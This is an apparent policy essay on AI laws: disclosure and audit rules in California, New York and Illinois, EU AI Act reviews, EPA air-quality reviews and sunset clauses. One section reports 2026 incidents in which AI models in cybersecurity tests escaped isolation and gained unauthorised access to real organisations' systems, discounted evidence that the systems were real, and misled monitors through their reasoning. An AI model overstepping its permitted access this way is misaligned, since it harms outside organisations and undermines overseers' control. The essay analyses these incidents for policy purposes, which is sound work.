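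Illinois's audits are the largest addition. An auditor with access to unredacted documents must say whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and must describe any material departures. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. The audit covers compliance, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework. It also doesn't directly cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section of the act.

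### The 2026 testing incidents

In 2026, several AI models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its own on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

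*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reports that the fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 test transcripts, missed it. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, which is conducting an independent investigation. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious.

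Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and often said so in their written reasoning. By September it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued their task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. When it recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour and published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study.

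This is the kind of evidence that a regime built to learn from failures needs, since it exposed a gap in the tests that developers rely on before release. Yet SB 53 probably required none of it. All three laws define a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and the result is death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
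- The developer loses control of a model, and the result is death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Anthropic reported no injuries and described nothing close to $1 billion in damage. Only the clause on deception could arguably apply. One set of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Weak evidence also suggested that what the model wrote did not always match its internal state. But biased reasoning can mislead a monitor without the model trying to deceive anyone, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, though METR could reach a different conclusion.

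New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, but their 72-hour reporting deadlines would have made no difference because the incidents fell outside the laws' definitions. Officials or auditors might still have learned something about the incidents through other requirements. California's emergency office would have received a summary, which it must keep confidential, if Anthropic had treated the tests as internal use and included the incidents in an assessment of catastrophic risk. An auditor under Illinois's law could have noticed the problem if Anthropic had promised in its framework to isolate its tests from the internet.

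No deadline would have revealed the January incident sooner either, because the developer did not know about it until August. The laws require developers to describe how they identify incidents, but each company decides how hard to look. In this case, the prospect of an outside investigation led to the discovery.

Anthropic later changed its explanation, and says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. A report written to a 72-hour deadline would probably be even less reliable, although it would give officials more time to limit the damage. All three laws allow a developer to correct its report later, but none requires a correction. The state could therefore still have the July explanation on file after the developer had abandoned it.

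### Objections to the disclosure laws

Some people who are wary of stricter AI rules support disclosure requirements. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. But the R Street Institute, another free-market group, includes New York's act in its "AI Terrible Ten" list of state policies and warns about paperwork and unclear reporting requirements.

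Companies with more than $500 million in revenue can probably handle the paperwork. They can put the required transparency report in a system card, the technical document developers often release with a model. The complaint about unclear requirements is more serious. A developer unsure whether an incident meets the definition may have only 72 hours to decide, and may have to explain its decision to three states.

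Developers can also be selective, because they design the assessments, write the summaries and choose what to redact to protect trade secrets or security. A company that never assesses a particular danger has no result to summarise. The laws limit this selectivity by forbidding materially false or misleading statements and by making developers keep the unredacted text for five years. Illinois also lets an auditor read it. These measures are better at exposing false claims than missing tests. They also put more open companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic's four incidents are public largely because it searched for them and chose to publish, and a rival that never searched would look safer.

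A related problem is that developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones that promise little. It would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to "take appropriate care" in security testing. A promise to confirm before every test that the model can't reach the internet is much more useful, but a company that made it and then ran a misconfigured test could be penalized, while a company with the vaguer promise might not be.

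One reply is that publication lets outsiders compare frameworks and ask why one company promises less than another. Developers must also justify material changes, so they can't quietly drop a commitment. New York may be able to demand more. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says California and New York require identical frameworks, but the wording of their laws differs slightly. California asks how a developer "approaches" each subject, whereas New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York has also given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. The Carnegie report on SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues lists the required level of detail among the early decisions that will shape California's system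 for years. If California accepts vague frameworks in the first year, companies will have little reason to improve them.

An audit could test whether a company keeps its promises, but there may be too few qualified auditors. Illinois requires auditors to have experience with specialists in frontier model safety, and bars an auditor and the developer it audits from having a financial interest in each other. AI companies also want to hire people with this expertise. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works at the California office that receives the incident reports. Singer and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

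Illinois requires yearly audits even if a developer can't find an auditor. However, the requirement starts 18 months after the governor signed the law, which gives new firms time to enter the business, and the guaranteed demand gives them a reason to, just as planned reviews create demand for research. Developers also choose and pay their own auditors, a weakness that having more auditors would not fix. The act forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still be lenient with a client in the hope of being hired again. A state agency could assign auditors instead, using the fees that large developers will pay.

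METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents shows how much access a useful examination may need. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR thinks necessary. Illinois guarantees auditors the materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, but lets developers restrict copying and note-taking. Those restrictions are understandable when a document describes a security weakness, but they could make complicated findings hard to check.

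Even good incident reports are of little use unless someone analyses them, and California's yearly report may contain little to analyse. Suppose the emergency office reviews four incidents in a year. It can tell the legislature that two of the four involved internal use. Explaining what went wrong may let readers identify the company, but without that explanation, other developers can't use the report to improve their tests.

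New York and Illinois have partly anticipated this. In their yearly reports, officials must cover other developments relevant to the law and recommend any changes to it, so they could discuss the testing incidents even though these fall outside the definition. Both states also charge large developers for the cost of running the system, which should help pay for staff to read what developers submit. SB 53 has no such charge, but it lets the emergency office and the Attorney General pass individual incident reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, who could then learn more than they would from the anonymised version.

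The narrow definition of an incident is harder to work around. In its first report, California could truthfully state that there were no critical safety incidents in 2026, even though models repeatedly broke into real systems that year. A legislator who read only that figure would underestimate the risk. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, but the state's yearly review of definitions does not cover the definition of an incident.

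The legislature could require developers to report any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, whether or not anyone is hurt. American aviation investigators already examine every civil accident, including those that kill nobody. Anthropic's search suggests that a reporting rule for incidents this serious would not overwhelm officials with trivial reports. The first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, but the state would have received four reports after the company sifted them.

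## Review clauses and who may act on them

Evidence from developers can improve a law only if somebody looks at it and acts. A review clause requires someone to reassess a rule, which stays in force in the meantime. Whoever drafts the clause has to make five choices, and the invented rule for medical chatbots includes all of them:

- when the review happens (18 months after the rule takes effect);
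- what is in scope (the 95 per cent pass mark and the test itself);
- who reviews (an independent panel);
- on what evidence (a sample of real conversations);
- what must follow (a decision by the regulator within three months, with reasons).

A poor choice on one point can make the rest of the clause ineffective. If the clause covered only the pass mark, the panel might find the written cases too easy but be unable to propose harder ones. If the regulator only had to receive the panel's report, it could leave the rule unchanged without explaining why.

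An ordinary power to amend lets a regulator change a rule at any time, but doesn't oblige it to check whether the rule still works. A busy regulator, or one that expects an unwelcome answer, can put this off for decades. A review clause obliges somebody to check, but that person may have no power to change anything. American air-quality law, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 combine the duty and the power in different ways:

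| | US air quality | EU AI Act, yearly review | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Every five years, or sooner | Every year | Every year, from January 2027 |
| Scope | Limits on six pollutants and the science behind them | The lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices | Three definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers |
| Reviewer | A scientific committee and the regulator | The European Commission | The state's Department of Technology |
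| Evidence | The latest science on health effects | Consultations and records of incidents | Recent developments, other governments' thresholds and public comments |
| What must follow | The regulator decides whether to change each limit | The Commission reports its findings | The department sends recommendations to the legislature |

### Fifty years of air-quality reviews

Since 1970, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had the power to revise its national air-quality limits. In 1977 Congress also required it to complete "a thorough review" of the limits and the science behind them by the end of 1980 and every five years after that, and to make whatever revisions are appropriate. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described this requirement as an "action-forcing device" that stops the limits from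 falling too far behind the science. According to McCray and colleagues, Congress added the requirement as a last-minute detail while reconciling two versions of the bill, but they consider it probably the most fully developed case of planned adaptation.

A review goes through these steps:

1. EPA's research staff summarise the science on a pollutant's effects.
2. Outside specialists check the summary under the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which is separate from the office that runs EPA's air pollution programme.
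3. The committee recommends whether to change the limit. Its advice is due about a year before EPA's own deadline.
4. EPA's policy staff advise the agency's head, the administrator, who decides. The limit must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the administrator may not consider what it will cost.
5. If the decision differs in an important respect from the committee's advice, EPA must explain why.

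People who object can then challenge the decision in court. The committee isn't wholly independent, because EPA appoints its members. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*, the agency asked for new nominees in May 2025, a few months after a new president took office.

Congress gave EPA considerably more money than the agency had requested for research on particulate matter, the tiny particles in smoke and exhaust. The National Research Council helped plan a ten-year programme to study the questions that the next reviews would have to answer. The stakes justified the expense. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that clean-air rules produced about three-quarters of the benefits of all federal regulation, and that 90 per cent of those clean-air benefits came from controlling particles. This implies that controlling one pollutant produced about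 two-thirds of the benefits of all federal regulation, though the estimates are very uncertain.

The research also changed what EPA measured. The early limits covered all suspended particles, including visible black smoke. After studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, EPA switched to measuring particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added limits for those under 2.5. A review that could only raise or lower the existing limit could not have made these changes.

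EPA has often missed its review deadlines. It set its limits for carbon monoxide in 1971 and has had ten review deadlines since 1980, but it has completed only three reviews, the last in 2011. EPA began several reviews of other pollutants only after it was sued and a court ordered it to proceed. In April 2017, for example, EPA's *Consent Decree Establishing Schedule for Final ISA, and Proposed and Final Rulemakings* (2017) committed the agency to a timetable for nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide. EPA finished those reviews in 2018 and 2019 and left both limits unchanged. McCray and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for science and policy of this complexity.

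A review deadline that is enforced through lawsuits works only if someone is willing to sue. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's survey from April, lists overdue reviews of the limits for ozone, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, lead and carbon monoxide. These reviews are still legally required. Environmental groups used to sue over such delays, but none had sued over these, because they expected to dislike the present EPA's conclusions and preferred to keep the old limits.

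### The particulate limit up to 2026

The annual limit for fine particles shows how the duty to review and the power to amend work together. In 2006 EPA kept the limit it had set in 1997, although its scientific advisers had recommended a stricter one. According to a statement by campaigners published by Common Dreams (2011), a 2009 court ruling required EPA to look again, but by late 2011 it had neither done so nor met its next five-year deadline. Campaigners then gave notice that they would sue. In 2012 EPA adopted a limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air.

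EPA completed another scheduled review in 2020, and this time the scientific committee was divided. Some members wanted to keep the limit because they thought the link between particles and early death was still very uncertain. Others pointed to studies that found the link even where the air was cleaner than the limit required. The administrator sided with the members who wanted no change.

A new administration took office a month later. In 2021 EPA identified further studies that might justify a stricter limit, and in 2022 it published a supplement to its 2019 summary of the science. The whole committee now agreed that 12 was too high. A majority recommended between 8 and 10, and a minority between 10 and 11. In March 2024 EPA set the limit at 9.

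The scheduled review left the limit unchanged, and EPA later lowered it in a revision outside the schedule. But that revision would have taken longer without the review system, because EPA already had a scientific summary to update and a committee to check the update. The committee's advice also gave the administrator a range of limits to choose from.

After the presidency changed again in 2025, EPA first told the court hearing a challenge to the new limit that it would write a replacement rule. In November it instead joined the states and industry groups challenging the rule and asked the court to strike the limit down. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, sees this as part of a wider effort to avoid the public procedure for changing a rule.

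EPA mainly argued that every revision, even one outside the five-year schedule, needs a thorough review first, and that a supplement didn't qualify. The D.C. Circuit unanimously disagreed in June 2026. The word "thorough" appears only in the sentence on five-year reviews, and the court thought that requiring a full review each time would stop EPA from responding promptly to new science. A revision outside the schedule must still protect health and rest on sound reasons, and EPA must still do the next scheduled review.

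The ruling could also help an administration that wants a weaker limit. Brittany Pemberton of the law firm Bracewell (2026) points out that the current EPA wanted to reconsider the limit and now knows it can do so without a thorough review. The agency would still need a scientific case for its number, and the committee agreed unanimously in its last advice that 12 was too high.

After the limit changes, states don't have to plan how to meet it until EPA names the areas that exceed it. EPA missed its two-year deadline for naming them. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026) reports that in July a federal court in California ordered EPA to name them by 6 February 2027. EPA began the process in October, while states and industry groups were asking the Supreme Court to hear the case. According to Jones's *PM2.5 violations after D.C.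 Circuit ruling* (2026), the limit of 9 was still in force in mid-November.

### Articles 7 and 112 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has several review clauses, all in one article. The text on the European Commission's *Article 112* page gives different parts of the Act different timetables, and other articles determine who can change each part:

| Part of the Act | Review | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
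| Uses on the high-risk list | Every year | The Commission, by delegated act |
| Prohibited practices | Every year | The Parliament and the Council, by amending the Act |
| The eight areas that high-risk uses must belong to | By August 2028, then every four years | The Parliament and the Council |
| The Act as a whole | By August 2029, then every four years | The Parliament and the Council |

The yearly reviews continue for as long as the Commission has the power to make delegated acts. The Commission must consider the views of the Parliament, the Council and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. It must send its findings to the Parliament and the Council, and propose amendments "if necessary". Article 112 doesn't require it to use its own power to change the high-risk list.

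Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use only if it finds that the use belongs to one of the eight areas, such as employment, education or law enforcement, and is at least as risky as those already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission must consider factors such as how widely people will use the system, what data it handles and how much harm it could do.

To remove a use from the high-risk list, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall protection people have under EU law. If lenders showed that their credit-scoring systems now rarely make serious errors, that might meet the first condition. But if the systems are reliable only because the Act requires lenders to test and monitor them, removing the use would reduce protection, and the Commission would have to leave it on the list. Article 7 therefore makes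 it hard for companies to argue that a rule should be abolished because they have a good record under it.

Because of the requirement about areas, the Commission could not add a dangerous new use that fell outside all eight, however strong the evidence. The legislators would have to create a new area, and the Commission's first scheduled report on whether they should is due in 2028.

### The first EU review

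The European Commission published its first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (COM(2026) 234), on 20 May 2026. For the review, the Commission asked member states for their views through the AI Board in May and June 2025, then held a public consultation that received 547 responses. It also examined all 3,791 incidents that an OECD database had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025.

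Its staff sorted the incidents by which part of EU law might apply. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or came under other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. About a tenth involved AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The staff also set aside hypothetical dangers and deepfakes that merely lacked a label. That left about 30 per cent, or roughly 1,100 incidents, to examine more closely. About two-thirds of these involved practices that the Act prohibits or perhaps should prohibit, and the rest fell in areas on the high-risk list.

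This is a sensible way to find gaps in a list, but the data were poor. The OECD database uses AI to collect incidents, mostly from news reports, and publishes only short summaries. The Commission often couldn't tell whether the Act covered an incident. It therefore gave few exact figures and used phrases such as "a considerable number" instead, so readers of the report can't work out how common any particular harm was.

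The consultation has a different weakness, because the Commission counted everyone who didn't answer the questions about the prohibited and high-risk lists as satisfied with them. Slightly more than 10 per cent of respondents proposed new prohibitions, and about 20 per cent suggested changes to the high-risk list. Some of those who didn't answer were probably satisfied, but others may have had no opinion or come to comment on something else.

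The review found one clear gap in the Act, which did not prohibit AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The Commission concluded that the existing bans on manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities didn't apply, because these systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. It called the omission a "potential regulatory gap" and said it would analyse the matter further.

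The Commission decided to wait on almost everything else. It said it would monitor chatbots that offer emotional support, AI used for debt collection, systems designed to be addictive, and AI-assisted scams, among others. Most member states that commented thought changes were premature. The prohibitions had applied only since February 2025, and nobody could enforce them until August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems had not started.

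That is a good reason not to judge how well those duties work, but a weaker reason not to change the list. The test in Article 7 is how dangerous a use is, and there can be evidence of danger before any duty applies. For example, some respondents wanted to ban emotion recognition in migration control, which is high-risk under the Act. The Commission saw no immediate need for a ban, because there was no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules gave too little protection. But those rules had not yet applied to anyone, so there could be no such evidence.

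The Commission has a reasonable point about uses whose status is unclear. It had not yet finished its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and a use that seems to be missing may already be covered. But waiting for experience could take a long time. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, so the Commission will have almost no more experience of them for its 2026 and 2027 reviews than it had for the first.

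The evidence was also old when the report appeared, since the incident data stopped in May 2025, almost a year earlier.

### Where the deepfake ban came from

In mid-June 2026, about four weeks after the review came out, the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to ban "nudifying" tools and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. The ban was part of the Digital Omnibus, the same amendment that postponed the high-risk duties. The timing alone does not show that the review worked as intended.

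The longer sequence of events suggests that the report published on 20 May did not prompt the ban. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify how the Act would take effect, and legislators added the ban during negotiations. They would have needed to agree on the text before the final vote, which leaves little time for the report to have influenced them. The report also did not recommend a ban. It described the Omnibus as a proposal about the timetable for high-risk systems and promised more analysis of the practice that the ban would cover.

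Public events are a more likely cause of the ban. In January 2026 there was an international outcry after users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children. The order of events doesn't prove that the outcry led to the ban. Commission officials may also have told the negotiators what their review was finding, but the published review can't have led to the ban.

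The Commission may also have missed a chance to include a ban in its own Omnibus proposal, before the outcry over Grok. The incidents it analysed had all happened by the end of May 2025, almost six months before the proposal, so it may have had time to finish its analysis first.

The legislators could add the ban quickly partly because a bill to amend the Act was already before them. Otherwise the Commission would have had to decide whether to propose one, and the Parliament and the Council would have had to start from the beginning.

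### California's yearly recommendations

SB 53's two thresholds, 10²⁶ computing operations for training a model and $500 million in revenue for a large developer, could both go out of date. As computing becomes cheaper, models that cross the computing threshold may be far behind the most advanced ones. Better training methods could also let a developer build an equally capable model with too little computing for the law to cover it.

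California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether and how to update them. The department must consider thresholds in federal and international rules, and comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and governments. It must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, whether the definitions are simple, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

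The California Department of Technology sends its recommendations to the legislature, which doesn't have to vote on them or reply. In May 2026 the department was still collecting public comments, due by 1 June, and had not published any recommendations, so it is too early to judge from experience whether the legislature will act on them.

An earlier version of the bill, described in the Assembly privacy committee's July 2025 analysis, gave the reviewer more power. It let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, first by January 2027 and then every year. The old definition would have stayed in force until the Attorney General adopted a new one. But the Attorney General had to weigh much the same factors as the department does now, and could not extend the law to poorer developers or those well behind the frontier. If such developers turned out to be dangerous, the Attorney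 General had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for it to pass a law.

According to the same committee's September 2025 analysis, the bill's supporters had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They replaced the Attorney General's power with the department's recommendations, dropped a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

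The final law also defines a critical safety incident more narrowly than the July version did. The July version included a loss of control that damaged property, but the final law requires death or injury. The older wording might have covered some of the 2026 cases in which AI models broke into outside systems during tests, depending on what damage they did. The yearly review can't restore that wording because it doesn't cover the definition of an incident.

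### Should reviewers be able to change the rule?

The first argument for delegating the power to change a rule is speed. Suppose that in March 2027 a wealthy developer uses a new method to train a model with only 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model is as capable as those SB 53 covers. Under the July 2025 version, the Attorney General could have brought the developer under the law by January 2028. Under the final law, the department might recommend a change around then. If the legislature passed a bill in 2028 that took effect in January 2029, the developer would have been outside the law for 22 months instead of 10.

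Delegation doesn't guarantee speed, however. EPA already had full power to change the particulate limit, but it took about three years to go from the new studies to a new limit. The EU's legislators, by contrast, banned nudifying tools in a few months. The Commission could have changed the high-risk list without new legislation, but decided not to. Delegation saves time only when the official wants to act and has a reasonably short procedure to follow.

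Advisory reviews leave decisions to elected legislators. It is reasonable to want this for SB 53's definitions, which determine which companies face fines of up to $1 million. Delegated rules can also change with elections, which makes it hard for companies and states to plan. EPA kept the particulate limit at 12 under one president, lowered it to 9 under the next, and then asked a court to undo the change.

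Supporters of delegation can answer that the legislature still sets the boundaries. The July version listed what the Attorney General had to consider and which developers had to be excluded, and California's voters elect the Attorney General. In the EU, the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act. Agencies also can't always reverse themselves. In the particulate case, EPA changed its position in 2025, but the limit stayed at 9 because the court rejected its arguments.

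Both arrangements carry a risk of capture by industry. A company affected by a definition has more reason to lobby over it than anyone else, and a technical rule that an agency revises every year gets little public attention. Companies are also better represented when agencies ask for comments. The EU's consultation drew responses from 150 companies and 93 associations, but from only 56 civil society groups and 5 consumer organisations. Legislatures usually work in public, which makes it harder to favour a company unnoticed.

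But SB 53 lost its audits and most of its maximum penalty while it was in the legislature, and several business groups opposed it. The committee's analysis doesn't identify who objected to the Attorney General's power, and some critics may have had good constitutional reasons. Anthropic, which the law regulates, supported the bill. Still, companies that oppose a rule can influence a legislature too. They may also find it easier to stop a recommendation than a regulation, because they only need the legislature to do nothing.

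The best protection against capture is probably in air-quality law, where outside scientists advise in public and an administrator who departs from their advice has to explain why. This doesn't prevent bad decisions, as the one in 2006 shows, but it gives courts and campaigners something to use against them. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a comparable scientific committee for its yearly review, although the Commission must consider the AI Board's views.

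California could also combine the two approaches by letting the department's recommendation take effect after, say, 90 days unless the legislature voted against it, much like an EU delegated act. Legislators would still have final authority, but an outdated definition would no longer stay in force just because they did not act.

### The choice that matters most

Of the five choices, what must follow a review seems to have the most effect on whether rules change. Frequency matters less. The EU reviews its lists five times as often as EPA is supposed to review its limits, but the first EU review changed nothing by itself. EPA's reviews have been late and irregular, yet they have both tightened and loosened limits.

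A review's scope, reviewers and evidence determine whether it finds a problem. The scope of California's review may cause it to miss problems with the definition of an incident. But finding a problem doesn't guarantee a fix. The Commission found the gap on sexual deepfakes and promised further analysis. EPA did not adopt the stricter limit that its independent advisers recommended in 2006.

Under air-quality law, an official with the power to change the limit must decide by a set date whether to change it, and must give reasons that a court can examine. The Commission can change the high-risk list, but its yearly duty is only to report. In California, the department cannot change the definitions, and the legislature is not required to respond.

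The comparison is thin because it sets almost fifty years of American reviews against one in the EU and none yet in California. A duty to decide doesn't guarantee that the rule will change, and it shouldn't. EPA has reviewed its carbon monoxide limits three times and kept them, which is a good result if the science supported them. A review clause can reasonably require a decision with reasons, even when the decision is to change nothing.

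Even a legal duty to decide depends on enforcement. The law requires a decision in each of the five overdue air-quality reviews, but nobody is asking a court to enforce that duty. A legislature could prepare for this by specifying what happens to a rule when its review is late.

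## Sunset clauses, which end a rule unless it is renewed

One way to deal with a late review is a sunset clause, which ends a rule or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If the law on medical chatbots had a three-year sunset, the duty to recognise 95 per cent of emergencies would end after three years unless legislators voted to keep it. They might let it lapse because it had failed, or because they were busy with other work, such as the budget.

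Other provisions with dates in them can look similar:

- Under a review clause, the rule stays in force even if nobody reviews it.
- A delayed start date, also called a sunrise clause, sets the day on which a rule begins. The AI Act's postponed high-risk duties have a start date but no end date.
- A moratorium forbids something for a time. A federal moratorium on state AI laws would stop states from enforcing them. If it had a sunset clause, the states could start again once it expired.

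*Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002), a report for the US Congress, explains that sunset laws usually combine the threat of termination with a framework for reviewing past performance. Without the review, legislators reach the deadline with no better evidence than they had when they passed the law. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* treats reviews as central to whether sunset clauses in emergency laws work.

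### Why the default matters

A legislature can repeal a permanent law and renew a temporary one, so the only formal difference is that the temporary law expires if the legislature does nothing. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) argues that this makes a large practical difference because passing a law is hard. An American federal law normally needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president. Opponents therefore need all three to repeal a permanent law, but only one to block the renewal of a temporary one.

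Legislators must pass a law with a sunset clause again if they want to keep it. Gersen argues that a permanent law also takes continuing effort, because its supporters must keep defending it against repeal, while opponents of a three-year law can wait for it to expire. He concludes that neither kind of law always takes less effort.

Gersen mainly argues that legislators know more by the second vote, so in an uncertain field they are more likely to choose the right policy. Venture capitalists do something similar when they fund a new company in stages and keep the option to stop. He also expects lobbyists to be more honest when they know they will have to come back. But if the first decision was probably right, a second vote adds little and gives opponents another chance to end the law. Legislators may also examine a law less carefully because it is temporary.

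Gersen particularly recommends temporary laws for newly recognised risks, because people tend to overestimate a danger just after a frightening event. He accepts that they may have underestimated it beforehand. A temporary law lets legislators respond at once and decide later, when they are calmer, whether to keep it. But renewal needs votes, and a sound rule may lapse because the public has stopped thinking about the risk.

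Lawyers often object that expiring laws leave people unsure what the law will be. Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, answers that some temporary uncertainty may be needed to keep laws in step with society, and that keeping them in step makes them more certain in the long run. She pairs sunset clauses with experimental legislation, which also expires after a fixed period. In another article from the same year, she recommends temporary rules, tested and reviewed systematically, when regulators can't make informed predictions about a new product. In other cases, such as driverless cars, she recommends waiting until the technology is in wide commercial use. Collingridge would have objected that the cars would be much harder to change by then.

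### What happened to American sunset laws

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. It gave each board and commission in the state's Department of Regulatory Agencies a six-year life, with a third of them due to end every other year from July 1977, according to the Nevada Legislature. *The Sunset Process*, a summary of the current system, explains that the department first reviews an agency's work. The legislature must then pass a bill to continue the regulation. If it doesn't, the agency has a year to close.

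By 1982, McMurtry reports, 36 states had some form of sunset law. Agencies and legislative committees had to do a lot of work to prepare for reviews. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who concluded in 1982 that "only trivial regulations" had disappeared, most of which legislators would probably have repealed anyway. Exceptions included Florida's trucking regulation, which the state let end in July 1980 before dealing with safety in later bills.

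Some states gave up the automatic ending. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* records that in 1992 one state ended the automatic expiry of its agencies every six years, so its legislature now has to pass a bill to close one. That made its sunset law close to a review clause. Texas kept its system, in which a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public makes recommendations on each agency. *Lessons On Regulatory Reform*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours deregulation, reports that the legislature has approved a large majority of them.

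The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a much more favourable study by Jones and Quandt (2025). Using about 60 years of data, they estimated that states that adopted sunset laws had 27 per cent higher output per person within ten years. That is implausibly large for laws that mostly required reviews of agencies, and the estimate became meaningfully smaller when they dropped states without a close match for comparison. Their finding that the gains tapered off after about five years is more believable. The summary suggests that the first reviews removed the weakest agencies and that the others then learned how to survive. The study measured economic output, so it can't show whether states kept good rules and ended bad ones.

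Congress has used sunset clauses more selectively. After the attacks of September 2001, it put end dates on several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act. Gersen describes an intense debate over their renewal. Congress extended them by three months in late 2005, then made most of them permanent in March 2006. It repeatedly extended the few that still had end dates. Those lapsed briefly in June 2015, before the USA FREEDOM Act restored them and ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. They lapsed again in March 2020.

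The change in 2015 is the best evidence that a sunset clause can force legislators to correct a law. The deadline gave Congress an occasion to act, but Congress had extended the relevant power several times while the phone programme was secret. It changed course only after Edward Snowden's leak in 2013 exposed the programme and supplied the evidence for changing the law.

Congress has let other federal laws expire, including a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons, which ended in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent, and the independent counsel law, which it had renewed several times. These cases can't show how often legislators renew laws without reading the evidence, because a vote to renew looks the same whether or not they read it.

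### Choosing the default

Let *p* be the chance that legislators are deadlocked when the expiry or review date arrives. Under a sunset clause, a deadlock ends the rule, so the risk is *p* × *G*, where *G* is the harm from losing a good rule. Under a review clause, a deadlock keeps the rule, so the risk is *p* × *B*, where *B* is the harm from keeping a bad one.

Suppose *p* is 30 per cent, and a legislature is considering two duties. One makes companies file a yearly form about their use of AI. The other makes developers guard against a catastrophe that would cost $500 billion. If this second duty works, it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by one percentage point a year.

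| | Yearly form | Duty against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year of losing the rule if it is good (*G*) | $2 million | $5 billion |
| Cost per year of keeping the rule if it is bad (*B*) | $10 million | $100 million |
| Risk with a sunset clause (*p* × *G*) | $0.6 million | $1.5 billion |
| Risk with a review clause (*p* × *B*) | $3 million | $30 million |

The form should have a sunset clause, and the duty against catastrophe should have a review clause. The value of *p* is the same in both formulas, so it affects how much the choice matters but not which clause each rule should have.

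Legislators also have to judge how likely the rule is to be good. If that chance is *q*, the sunset clause risks *p* × *q* × *G* and the review clause risks *p* × (1 − *q*) × *B*. The review clause is then safer when

*q* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *G*)

The threshold for the form is 83 per cent, so it should expire unless legislators are quite sure that it is useful. The duty against catastrophe has a threshold of 2 per cent, so a legislature should keep it by default even if it gives the duty only a one-in-twenty chance of working.

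A deadline could plausibly make deadlock less likely, because both sides know what will happen if they don't agree. But even if the sunset clause cut the chance of deadlock from 30 to 5 per cent, the risk of losing the duty against catastrophe would still cost $250 million a year, compared with $30 million with a review clause.

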